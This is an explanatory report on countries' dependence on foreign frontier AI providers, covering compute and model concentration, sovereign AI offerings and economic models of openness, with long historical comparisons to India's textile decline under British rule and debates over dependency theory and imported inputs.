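# National Dependence on Foreign Frontier AI Providers and the Erosion of Domestic Capacity

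## What does it mean for a country to depend on foreign frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which can write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies make these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, which this report calls the producer states. Most other countries buy access from these companies. This report calls them dependent states, because their supply comes from companies under another state's jurisdiction. Countries have depended on foreign cloth, oil and machinery before, and they faced much the same questions about what they gained by buying abroad, what they risked, and whether they would lose the ability to do the work themselves.

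### How a foreign model reaches a user

Suppose a labour ministry wants software to sort letters from people who appeal against a benefit decision. The provider has already done the expensive work of training the model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips processed a vast body of text and adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until the model could continue a text well. Further training taught it to follow instructions. Anyone with the weights and the necessary computers can run the model, but the ministry does not have the weights. Its software sends each letter over the internet to the provider's servers through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another. The servers run the letter through the weights, a step called inference, and return an answer. If the provider closes the account, the ministry keeps its letters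 and old answers, but its software can no longer sort new letters.

This is the most common arrangement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models from 2025, 45 of which were available through an API. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the ministry could run one of these open-weight models on its own machines.

A local firm may well have written the ministry's letter-sorting program, but this application may still depend on four foreign suppliers, one each for the model, the cloud, the data centres and the chips. The application calls on the model, which runs in a cloud, a service that rents out computing power. The cloud runs in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling to the machines that hold the specialised chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Stanford HAI's figures, and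 one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

### Where the computing power and the models are

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Washington think tank updated in August 2026, puts 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. Its footnote leads to a June 2025 item from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which placed about three-quarters of the performance of AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the database behind those shares covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, though it thought the distribution was broadly representative, and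 it has since retired the database. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound. The database also counted clusters of suitable chips regardless of how their owners used them, so the shares do not measure computing power for frontier AI specifically. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer estimates, published in October 2026 and based on customs records and domestic production data, that put the two countries' combined share at about 82 percent. The methods behind the 90 and 82 percent figures differ too much to conclude from the drop that computing power has become more widely spread. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* measures data centre capacity instead, and Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*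 (2026) gives the capacity figures in gigawatts.

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI chip clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power, by the country where it ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power, by owner | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
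| Data-centre capacity (86% for both together) | 2025 report | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | Microsoft, Campus Technology |

China's share is largest in the last row, which measures electrical capacity and includes machines not used for AI. Its share is smallest by ownership, partly because that estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled through 2025 are equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of China's total. For a dependent state, the share left for other countries matters more than the split between the United States and China. By location, all other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth of the chips, and American companies own some of those.

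The pattern is similar for models. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. Researchers choose the notable models by hand, so the counts are not exhaustive. Microsoft found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. According to the table Campus Technology reproduces, China's best model trailed the American frontier by 5.3 months, South Korea's by 5.9, and Israel's, the last of the seven, by 11.

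Those lags describe the models of 2025. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 55, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) points to Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A buyer who wants neither an American nor a Chinese model therefore has other options, though they are usually less capable.

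### When an import becomes a dependence

A country that imports a good, even for centuries, depends on its supplier only if three conditions hold at once. First, losing the good would do serious harm. Second, substitutes are poor after accounting for the switching cost, which is what a user must spend or lose to change suppliers. Third, the supplier, or the government whose orders it obeys, can withhold the good.

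The first two conditions fit in one line. Let *v* be the value per month that a country gets from the foreign good, *o* the value per month of its outside option (the best it can get with no deal), and *c* the one-off switching cost. A cut-off of *T* months then costs

*L* = (*v* − *o*)*T* + *c*.

Dependence is high when *L* is large and someone abroad has the power to impose it, whether or not they are likely to use that power. The outside option is usually worst in the first weeks and improves as people find alternatives, so a country may depend heavily on a supplier over one winter but hardly at all over ten years.

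Finns drink a lot of coffee and Finland grows none, but this meets none of the conditions for dependence. A shortage would only be unpleasant, dozens of countries export beans, and no government controls enough of the supply to cause a shortage there.

Natural gas supplied through a single pipeline meets all of these conditions. Homes and factories need it, a terminal for importing gas by ship takes time to build, and the exporter can cut off the supply. Storage reduces the harm of a cutoff, since a country with full tanks has some months to look for other supplies.

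Dependence on an online model is harder to judge because it varies so much with the use. *v* − *o* is small if the ministry's clerks can go back to reading letters themselves, and large if nobody remembers how the office worked without the software. Several companies sell comparable models, but a second American provider is no protection against an order from Washington. Switching is also laborious. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, lists what leaving a cloud provider can involve: rewriting applications for a different API, transferring large datasets, replacing the systems that check identities and monitor the service, redoing any custom training, and retraining staff. A country can't stockpile inference as it can gas, so the service stops the day access does. The US government can also withhold access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that foreign officials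 have worried about an American "kill switch" since the government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026.

Putting the servers inside the country does not remove that power. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) examines the "sovereign" clouds that American companies sell abroad. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so it can't read their data. But Microsoft and Amazon also promise to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which suggests that they could still be subject to one.

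A country that has downloaded a model's weights, and has the machines and staff to run them, can keep using the model whatever happens abroad, because no provider can recall the file. It may still rely on foreigners for the next version, software updates and replacement chips, as Tran notes of models on domestic servers. But losing these would do harm over months and years, which leaves time to adjust.

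### Building, running, evaluating, governing

Domestic capacity is what people and institutions in a country can do for themselves. It has at least four parts, and a country can have some without the others more easily than talk of "AI powers" suggests.

The ability to build is the ability to train a competitive model, and South Korea has a good deal of it. A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, from scratch in about 73 days. According to CNAS, it used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, even though the consortium included a Korean chip company. Korea could design and train the model but relied on an American company for the chips.

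Running a model means operating it on machines under the country's own control. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the telecoms company Telconet has installed an "AI factory", Nvidia's name for a ready-made AI data centre, in Ecuador for local uses such as urban safety. Ecuador is not among the seven countries with a model in Microsoft's top 200, so it can run kinds of models that it has not shown it can build. Control over the machines can also be partial. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud keeps government data in the emirate on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but CNAS lists the American company Oracle as its operator.

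Evaluating a model means testing what it can do and where it fails, rather than relying on the supplier's claims. Skilled testers with access to a model can learn a lot about it without being able to make one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models from American companies, although Britain produced only one notable model in 2025.

Governing AI means setting rules for it and enforcing them. According to Stanford HAI, the European Union has since August 2025 required providers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them, and required providers whose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. The EU sets these rules even though few of the models come from Europe. Legal authority does not give a country the other abilities, however. Tran points out that a regulator with strong powers may have too few qualified staff to use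 them, so it can demand a risk assessment but cannot judge whether the assessment is any good.

### Why "AI sovereignty" has no agreed meaning

Governments tend to discuss these issues as "AI sovereignty", but people use the term to mean different things. The World Economic Forum defines it as reducing reliance on foreign technology through domestic development, in a definition quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. IBM defines it as the capacity of a nation or an organisation to control its AI systems, so a bank could have it too. Stanford HAI defines it as a state's capacity to decide independently how to develop, use and govern AI. A country that imported nearly all its AI could meet Stanford HAI's definition if it had chosen to do so and could change its mind, but it would by definition fail the Forum's.

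The disagreement is about substance as well as wording. Tran, reviewing the literature, finds that authors disagree about who should hold control (states, firms, communities or individuals), what they should control, and who should benefit. CSET proposes the term "partial sovereignty" because countries combine domestic and foreign layers. India, for example, develops its own language models and datasets but gets much of its cloud capacity and its chips from American companies.

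Companies that sell AI hardware have also shaped the term. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Nvidia benefits from a definition under which every country needs a data centre, because it sells the chips. Sovereign AI projects reportedly bring it about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

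### Three claims that need separate evidence

How risky dependence is depends on what suppliers and governments might do, and the evidence is their record of cutting customers off, raising prices or threatening to do either. A country can depend heavily on a supplier at little risk if the supplier would lose as much from a cut-off as the country would.

The risk of dependence does not by itself justify spending money on a domestic model. Contracts with providers in different producer states, downloaded weights or a team of good evaluators might make the country safer for less money. A home-built model may also leave the country reliant on foreign chips, as A.X K1 did. A country can have reasons to build a model even if nobody fears a cut-off, for instance if foreign models handle the national language badly.

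Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the trade-off into a small model. A government chooses how open to be to foreign AI, from *O* = 0 (closed) to *O* = 1. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more slowly as *O* rises, and an exposure cost of *pO*. The government puts weight α on sovereignty and 1 − α on the benefits of openness, and λ measures its aversion to risk. It should open up until the last step gains as much as it costs:

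(1 − α)*gk* / (1 + *kO*) = λ*p*, which gives *O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*,

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Complete closure is right only if even the first step towards openness costs more than it brings. That seems unlikely for most countries, given how much better the foreign models are, but the answer depends on *g* and *p*, and neither is easy to measure.

The claim that dependence erodes capacity is about what happens while supply continues. Even with a completely reliable supplier, engineers who would have learned by building may go into other work, firms that might have competed may never start, and officials may lose the ability to judge what they buy. Singh and Sengupta's equations omit this effect. In them, domestic capacity rises with public spending, and openness never lowers it. If foreign AI does wear down skills at home, the best level of openness is lower than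 their formula gives. Whether imports erode a country's capacity was disputed long before AI, and historians have argued about the case of Indian cloth for more than a century.

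## How did India lose its textile industry under British rule?

Around 1700 India made more cotton cloth than any other country and sold it across Asia, Africa and Europe. The East India Company, a London trading firm, later conquered most of the country, and the British Crown took over from it in 1858. By around 1900 India was buying over 40 percent of Britain's cloth exports. Historians agree on this outline, but not on when the industry declined, how many people lost work, or how much of the decline British rule caused.

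### Exports first, then the home market

India's great advantage was cheap, skilled labour. Broadberry and Gupta estimate in *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* that around 1680, cotton workers in Lancashire, later the centre of the British industry, earned four times as much as those in India. Villages across India wove coarse cloth for local use, while Gujarat, the Punjab, Bengal and the south-eastern coast made finer cloth for distant buyers. From 1700 to 1704, the East India Company shipped about 600,000 pieces of cloth a year to Britain, and its Dutch rival shipped about 310,000 a year to Europe.

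British wool and linen makers lobbied against these imports. Parliament banned printed Indian calicoes in 1701, and in 1721 it banned white cottons unless merchants re-exported them. These Calico Acts stayed in force until 1774. Even so, the Company shipped 600,000 to 800,000 pieces in most years up to 1750, many of them for re-export and some probably for smugglers.

Indian cloth lost market share abroad before it did at home. Its share of the West African trade fell from about 38 percent in the 1730s to 22 percent in the 1780s and 3 percent in the 1840s, according to figures from the historian Joseph Inikori cited in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005). Exports to Britain fell from 2.2 million pieces a year in the 1790s to 271,000 in the 1830s, while total exports fell less, from 4.5 million to 3 million.

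British cloth took longer to win the Indian market because shipping added to its price. According to an 1886 estimate reproduced by Broadberry and Gupta, its share of Indian cloth consumption rose from 4 percent in the early 1830s to 35 percent in the late 1850s and 58 percent in 1880–81. By then India had its own steam-powered mills. One had opened near Calcutta in the 1830s, but the industry's lasting growth began with the mills that opened in Bombay in the 1850s.

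*Essays in the Economic History of India* (Nagar, 2024) estimates employment by combining figures for output per worker with the economic historian Tirthankar Roy's output estimates, slightly adjusted. *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar, 2026) takes a similar approach. The table gives the 2024 results, with cloth in millions of square yards and workers in millions.

| Year | Hand-woven cloth | Indian mill cloth | Net cloth imports | Hand spinners | Hand weavers |
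|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1,066 | 0 | −25 | 4.35 | 2.65 |
| 1840 | 1,027 | 0 | 198 | 3.84 | 2.55 |
| 1860 | 1,035 | 0 | 825 | 4.54 | 2.57 |
| 1880 | 677 | 124 | 1,332 | 2.89 | 1.68 |
| 1900 | 1,144 | 551 | 2,118 | 0–0.81 | 2.84 |
| 1920 | 1,284 | 1,700 | 1,366 | 0–0.81 | 2.43 |
| 1940 | 1,945 | 3,949 | 535 | 0.81 | 2.10 |

Net exports were only about 2 percent of output in 1820, so the home market mattered far more for jobs. The early rows are uncertain. Another historian, Amalendu Guha, estimated that hand weavers had 419 million pounds of yarn available in 1850, more than twice what Roy's figures imply for 1860.

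### What the fall from 25 percent to 2 percent measures

The best-known figures in this debate come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reproduces a version in which South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5 percent in 1750 to 1.7 percent in 1900, while Britain's rose from 1.9 to 18.5 percent. But a region's share also depends on how much the rest of the world produces. If South Asia's output had stayed the same while world output grew tenfold, its share would still have fallen to 2.45 percent.

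Bairoch also estimated manufacturing output per person, which avoids this problem. On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives India 7 in 1750, 6 in 1830, 3 in 1860 and 1 in 1900. Bairoch therefore thought the decline was real as well as relative. But the figures are crude because they are such small whole numbers, and they fit badly with Roy's estimates, in which Indian hand looms and mills together wove 59 percent more cloth in 1900 than in 1820. Cotton was the largest industry, so output per person could hardly have fallen by five-sixths after 1830 unless most other trades had nearly vanished.

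Output is also a poor guide to employment. By Nagar's estimates, 133,000 mill workers in 1900 spun more than three times as much yarn as 4.5 million hand spinners had in 1860. Clingingsmith and Williamson therefore define deindustrialization by employment, calling it "strong" if the number of manufacturing workers falls and "weak" if only their share of the workforce does.

### Expensive grain, then cheap British cloth

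Clingingsmith and Williamson argue that India's troubles began well before British factory cloth arrived. Their model has three sectors: cloth, grain, and export crops such as opium and raw cotton. World markets set the price of cloth, *p*<sub>T</sub>, and of export crops. Grain was too bulky to trade over long distances, so its price depended on Indian harvests. Workers can move between sectors and live close to subsistence, so the money wage *w* has to rise with the price of grain. Employers hire cloth workers until one more would cost as much as the extra cloth is worth. Leaving out a constant, this gives

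*L*<sub>T</sub> = (*A p*<sub>T</sub> / *w*)<sup>1/(1−γ)</sup>,

where *L*<sub>T</sub> is the number of cloth workers, *A* is productivity, and γ, between 0 and 1, is lower the faster extra workers become less useful. Employment therefore depends on *w*/*p*<sub>T</sub>, the wage measured in cloth. If γ is one half, a doubling of that wage cuts employment to a quarter.

When the monsoon fails, grain becomes expensive and weavers need more money to eat, but foreign buyers will not pay more for Indian cloth when they can get cloth elsewhere. Some weaving becomes unprofitable, and people leave it. British machines have the same effect because they lower the price of cloth (*p*<sub>T</sub>) while the price of grain stays the same. A boom in export crops reduces cloth's share of employment but not the number of cloth workers, because the model assumes that more labour is always available at the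 subsistence wage.

Clingingsmith and Williamson attribute the high price of grain to the breakup of the Mughal Empire and to more frequent drought. The empire, which had ruled most of the subcontinent, broke up after 1707. Its successor states took half or more of the harvest in revenue, compared with at most 40 percent before, and their wars took men and bullocks away from farms. Droughts also became more common, from about one year in ten in the 1730s to two in five by 1813.

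Their price series fit this account. By 1805–1810, a piece of cloth bought less than a fifth of the grain it had bought in 1765–1770. Wages measured in cloth more than doubled between 1765 and 1810, and again between 1810 and 1850. They conclude that expensive grain was the main cause of the decline from about 1750 to 1810, when India lost its export markets. From 1810 to 1860, British factories, cheaper shipping and free trade mattered more, and India lost much of its home market. After 1860 these pressures eased and industry slowly recovered.

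They also compare India's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) with those of other countries. India's rose by 29 percent between the early 1800s and the late 1850s, while Egypt's rose to about two and a half times their earlier level in 35 years. They infer that domestic causes mattered more in India, since world prices did less to push it towards farming.

The wage evidence is thin, however. The series has money wages only for 1750, 1807 and 1816, and the figures between those years are straight-line estimates. The cloth prices up to 1820 are London prices for muslins and calicoes, although most Indian weavers made coarser cloth for local buyers. Prices can indicate that weaving became less profitable, but they don't measure how many people gave it up.

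Nagar's estimates of yarn use in Bengal suggest that the decline came later. Hand weavers there used 23 to 25 million pounds of yarn a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and just under 30 million for decades after 1757. Nagar finds no large fall until the 1860s. Company purchases might have hidden an earlier decline for a time, but Nagar notes that they cannot explain why yarn use grew between 1815 and 1860.

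### High wages and British machines

Broadberry and Gupta explain how Britain overtook India in textiles by comparing labour costs per unit of cloth (the wage divided by output per worker). Around 1770, British wages were 6 times Indian wages, but British workers produced about 2.5 times as much, so Britain's labour cost per unit was 2.4 times India's. By 1820, British wages were 5.2 times Indian wages and British workers produced 16 times as much, which reduced Britain's labour cost per unit to about a third of India's.

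In their view, high wages helped cause this change because British producers could not afford to copy Indian hand methods and had to look for ways to save labour. By one rough estimate, an Indian hand spinner around 1780 needed 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn. Crompton's mule, a hand-driven machine with many spindles, cut this to 2,000 hours, and an automatic version cut it to 135 by 1825. Expensive raw cotton delayed the effect on prices. British mills paid almost five times the Indian price for it in the early 1790s, but only about a quarter more by the early 1820s.

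These figures allow a rough check on the grain argument. Indian cotton workers' weekly earnings rose from 1s 6d to 2s between 1770 and 1820. If they had not risen at all, British labour costs in 1820 would have been 42 percent of India's instead of 32 percent, and Britain would still have outcompeted India easily. If British productivity had not risen, British labour costs would have been more than double India's. India may well have lost sales because of expensive grain in the eighteenth century, when the two countries' costs were closer, but by 1820 machines were enough to give Britain the advantage. This check relies on Broadberry and Gupta, who infer the growth in British productivity from falling export prices and assume that Indian productivity did not change.

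Prasannan Parthasarathi, a historian of South India, argued in 1998 that workers there earned low money wages but lived as well as workers in southern England because grain was cheap. Nagar re-examined the records of Francis Buchanan, who surveyed the region around 1800, and concluded that living standards were in fact low. This dispute doesn't affect how competitive Indian cloth was, because foreign buyers cared about its price in silver, not what Indian wages could buy at home.

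### Tariffs and colonial rule

Indian nationalists blamed British policy. R. C. Dutt made deindustrialization a major theme of Indian history in 1906, and Jawaharlal Nehru argued in 1947 that the colonial government had let British factories destroy artisans' work without protecting or helping Indian industry. Karl Marx had earlier quoted a governor-general as saying, "The bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India." The historian Morris D. Morris later searched the governor-general's report and papers for these words but did not find them.

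The tariffs favoured Britain. In the mid-1820s it charged Indian calicoes a duty of about two-thirds of their value, which it cut to 10 percent by 1832, while British cottons entered India at roughly 2.5 percent. Under pressure from Lancashire, the colonial government abolished its cotton duties in 1882. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) reports that India's tariffs averaged 3 percent in 1885, compared with about 30 percent in the United States and Latin America. When the government needed money and restored a cotton duty in 1894, it also imposed an excise, a tax on domestic production, so that Indian mills would gain no advantage. From 1896 it taxed both imported cloth and Indian mill cloth at 3.5 percent, and the excise lasted until the mid-1920s.

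British duties do not explain why Indian cloth also lost markets outside Britain. They do not seem to have been decisive in Dacca either, a Bengali city famous for its muslins, where the East India Company closed its trading station in 1818. The historian D. B. Mitra, whom Broadberry and Gupta quote, attributed the closure to the falling price of similar English goods rather than to the duty.

The earlier Calico Acts may have mattered more. Parthasarathi's later work stresses that Britain protected its cotton manufacturers while they learned to match Indian cloth, and that the colonial government gave Indian industry no comparable help. Broadberry and Gupta think the Acts had little net effect, because traders got around them and a secure home market might have weakened the pressure to innovate. But they acknowledge that the amount of smuggling is hard to establish, and re-exports roughly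 matched imports while the bans were in force, so the protection may have been more effective than they think.

Colonial rule also affected weavers because the Company both bought their cloth and collected taxes. After 1760 it sometimes offered Bengal's weavers less than their costs. *On Colonialism and the Indian Economy* blames the "drain", the transfer of wealth from India to Britain, for impoverishing Bengal and Bihar, and describes the ruin of Indian merchants as well as artisans. Clingingsmith and Williamson put the transfer at about £1 million a year at its peak in 1784–1792, or less than 2 percent of British industrial output. They add that it increased demand for Indian textiles, because Britons used cloth to send their fortunes home. Both accounts can be true, since the transfer could bring orders to weavers while impoverishing the people whose taxes paid for it.

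### Who lost work in Bihar?

The economist Amiya Bagchi tried to count the losses in Gangetic Bihar, in eastern India. He compared the occupations that Francis Buchanan, a Company surveyor, recorded there in 1809–1813 with the 1901 census. The share of the population that lived off industry fell to 8.5 percent, from either 21.6 or 28.5 percent depending on how many people one assumes each spinner supported.

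Most of the lost livelihoods were in spinning. On the lower estimate, spinners and their dependants made up 10.3 percent of the population at the start, and weavers and theirs 2.3 percent. By 1901 the two groups together made up 1.3 percent. Most spinners were women who worked at home in the afternoons. They earned about 3.25 rupees a year, against 8 for a male day labourer, so less income was lost than the headcount suggests, though the loss would still have hurt a poor household badly.

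*The Deindustrialization of India in the Nineteenth Century* (Vicziany, 1979) challenged Bagchi's methods. Nagar thinks Buchanan overestimated Bihar's population and therefore its number of spinners. Nagar accepts that Bihar's textile industry declined but doubts that this was typical of India. South Bihar had about half as many looms in the early 1940s as Buchanan had counted, but hand weavers in Madras, in the south, used more yarn in the twentieth century than before. Bagchi's figures are good evidence that hand spinning collapsed in one region, but they cannot be generalized to India as a whole.

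### What could an independent government have done?

An independent government could have taxed British cloth and left its own mills untaxed. This would not have saved the hand spinners for long, because Indian mills would have undersold them too. Nagar simulated an India closed to trade, once with only hand methods and once with modern machines from 1880, and concluded that technology did more than trade to reduce employment. A tariff on yarn would have raised hand weavers' costs.

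A tariff could more plausibly have helped India develop mills sooner. Net cloth imports grew by about 500 million square yards between 1860 and 1880, four times as much as Indian mill output did. With a tariff, Indian mills might have won more of that market and cut their costs through experience, as French cotton spinners did when the Napoleonic Wars kept British yarn out. India raised its tariffs in the 1920s and 1930s. Mill output more than doubled between 1920 and 1940 and net imports fell by about 60 percent, though a nationalist boycott of foreign cloth also contributed.

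India's textile industry faced obstacles besides policy. Between 1860 and 1940, India's jute mills decisively beat their British rivals under the same government, but its cotton mills did not. Nagar (2025) argues that low wages should have given both industries a cost advantage, which suggests that the cotton mills had productivity problems of their own.

Independence would not have guaranteed better policy either. China kept its own government, although treaties limited its tariffs, and its share of world manufacturing fell from 33 percent in 1750 to 6 percent in 1900. According to Nagar, the Qing rulers obstructed modern cotton spinning because they feared losing power, whereas British India let anyone import the machines. The best case for an independent Indian government is that it might have combined this openness to machinery with moderate tariffs and help for new mills.

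### When imports destroyed capacity and when they sustained it

Imports did the most damage where they replaced goods made by people who had little else to sell. Mill yarn was cheaper, stronger and more even than most hand-spun yarn. Many women kept spinning by hand as their earnings fell, probably because they had no better work.

Weavers used the same yarn as a raw material, and it was usually their largest expense. Roy has stressed how hand weavers survived by buying cheap machine-made yarn, at first from Britain and later from Indian mills as well. Clingingsmith and Williamson object that cheap yarn helped weavers everywhere, so it cannot explain how Indian weavers remained competitive with foreign ones. Nagar answers that many Indian weavers made different cloth. A power loom was fastest at long runs of plain cloth, such as men's dhotis, but a patterned sari needed frequent changes of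 coloured yarn, which slowed the machine.

This protected only some weavers. The number of weavers fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, as railways carried mill cloth inland and the American Civil War drove up the price of Indian cotton. Those who made plain cloth lost income and many left the trade, but Nagar finds no long-term fall in weavers' average earnings, measured in rice. After 1900 many weavers adopted the flying shuttle, which carries the thread across the loom faster. Hand-loom output rose by 70 percent between 1900 and 1940, while the number of weavers fell by a quarter because each could make more.

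The mills depended on imports too, buying nearly all their machinery abroad and at first bringing in many of their managers and skilled workers. These imports built up Indian industry because local investors had the money to buy the machines, the freedom to run them and a large market nearby. However, Roy finds in *Useful & Reliable* that foreign technology raised productivity in Indian manufacturing but left large areas of the country untouched. A woman in Bihar who had lived by spinning could buy cheaper cloth from a Bombay mill, but she was unlikely to get a job there.

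## Does relying on imported technology hold a country back?

British yarn helped India's weavers survive but put its hand spinners out of work. In the decades after 1945, economists argued about what such trade does to poor countries. Most of these countries exported crops and minerals and bought their machinery from a few rich ones. Some economists in Latin America thought this exchange would keep the poor countries poor.

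### Why coffee might lose value against machines

In 1950 Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations, and his German-born colleague Hans Singer separately argued that primary goods (crops, minerals and other raw materials) tend to lose value relative to manufactures. Prebisch used British trade figures, which showed that the same quantity of primary goods bought about a third fewer manufactures by the 1930s than in the 1870s. This was puzzling because productivity had grown faster in industry than in farming, so competition should have made manufactures relatively cheap. Farming countries could then have shared in technical progress without building factories, as the encyclopedia entry *Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* explains.

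Part of the answer lies in demand. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on manufactures. Let *p* be the price of primary goods relative to manufactures. If world income grows by *g* percent a year, *p* changes by roughly

[(η<sub>P</sub> − η<sub>M</sub>)*g* − (*s*<sub>P</sub> − *s*<sub>M</sub>)] / σ

percent a year. Here η is the percentage by which demand for each kind of good rises when income rises by 1 percent, *s* is the growth of its supply, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between the two. Suppose income grows by 3 percent, η is 0.6 for primary goods and 1.2 for manufactures, σ is 1, and both supplies grow equally fast. Primary goods then lose 1.8 percent a year and half their relative value in about 38 years. But if the supply of manufactures grows two points faster, *p* rises slightly, as the older economists expected.

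Prebisch and Singer therefore needed a second argument, about who keeps the gains from higher productivity. Coffee growers compete with thousands of others, and their labourers have few other jobs to go to. When growers become more efficient, the price falls and foreign coffee drinkers benefit. Manufacturers have fewer rivals and their workers often have unions, so more of the gain goes into profits and wages. *Trends and Cycles in Real Commodity Prices* gives this contrast as one of the standard reasons for expecting a decline in real commodity prices, but raises the question of whether it applies before the twentieth century. In the nineteenth century, many commodity exporters had a boom in their terms of trade.

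Critics soon found weaknesses in the British figures. Import prices included freight, which had become much cheaper, so part of the apparent fall in commodity prices was a fall in shipping costs. The figures also made little allowance for differences in quality, such as a tractor costing more than a plough but doing far more work.

Longer price series give the thesis partial support. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), Harvey, Kellard and colleagues tested 25 commodities over four centuries and found a significant downward trend in eleven, for all or part of the period. The other fourteen showed no significant fall, so an exporter of a particular crop still had a fair chance of escaping the trend. In *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth, and Interest Rates* (2017), they combined commodities into one index, which also trended downwards. An earlier version divides the decline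 into four periods, beginning in 1650, 1821, 1873 and 1947, and prices mostly fell faster in each period than in the one before.

A falling price does not by itself make the exporter poorer. If coffee growers double their output per worker and the price drops by a quarter, each worker still earns 50 percent more. The thesis is that the gains from trade are divided unequally, which is a weaker claim than that poor countries would do better without trade.

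### Dependence with and without growth

Dependency theory made the stronger claim that ties to richer economies kept poorer ones from developing. Its best-known statement, Andre Gunder Frank's *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966), described the world economy as a chain of "metropolises" and "satellites". In Frank's account, landowners took a surplus from peasants, merchants in the provincial capital took part of it from the landowners, and so on up to firms in New York or London. Capital that could have built local industry left the country. Frank wrote that today's rich countries had once been undeveloped but never *under*developed, because no outside metropolis had held them back.

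This theory predicts that satellites industrialise fastest when their ties to the metropolis are weakest. Frank pointed to the growth of Latin American industry during the world wars and the Depression, and French cotton spinning under the Napoleonic blockade fits as well. South Korea and Taiwan do not fit this prediction, because both grew extremely fast from the 1960s while they depended on American markets and Japanese machinery. A broadly admiring review, *Andre Gunder Frank*, concedes that some of Frank's claims proved wrong and that parts of the work lacked evidence.

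Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist and later the country's president, and the Chilean historian Enzo Faletto offered a version of the argument that is harder to refute. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969) they accepted that a dependent country could industrialise. Foreign carmakers were building factories in São Paulo to sell to Brazilians, and the economy was growing. But Brazil could not expand its industry without machine tools, designs and finance from abroad. How much it gained depended on its politics, especially on which local groups had allied with the foreign firms. Cardoso later called this "associated-dependent development".

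Growth alone therefore cannot show whether a country is dependent in their sense. But it can refute Frank, and it matters a good deal to people choosing between foreign technology and none.

### What happened when firms could import better inputs

Economists have since measured how foreign inputs affect the firms that buy them. In *Trade Liberalization, Intermediate Inputs and Productivity*, Amiti and Konings (2007) used Indonesia's annual census of manufacturers with at least 20 employees, which covered about 15,000 firms a year from 1991 to 2001. Average tariffs on final goods fell from 21 to 8 percent over the period, but the cuts varied by industry. Amiti and Konings calculated an input tariff for each of 288 industries by weighting the tariff on each input by its share of costs. If steel made up 70 percent of an industry's input costs and rubber 30 percent, its input tariff was 70 percent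 of the steel tariff plus 30 percent of the rubber tariff.

They then compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit a whole island in a given year. When input tariffs fell by 10 percentage points, productivity rose by 12 percent in firms that imported inputs and 3 percent in firms that did not. An equal cut in the tariff on a firm's own product, which exposed it to more foreign competition, raised productivity by 1 to 6 percent, depending on the method.

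A Mexican refrigerator maker shows how this can happen. It had opposed free trade with the United States because it expected American rivals to destroy it. Its refrigerators broke down early because their Mexican compressors were poor. Once it could buy American compressors, it became one of the largest suppliers to the American market. The Indonesian data could not show whether firms gained from better quality, wider choice or learning from foreign parts. The study also measured productivity from revenue, so higher profit margins could explain some of the gain, although importers gained in both competitive and concentrated industries.

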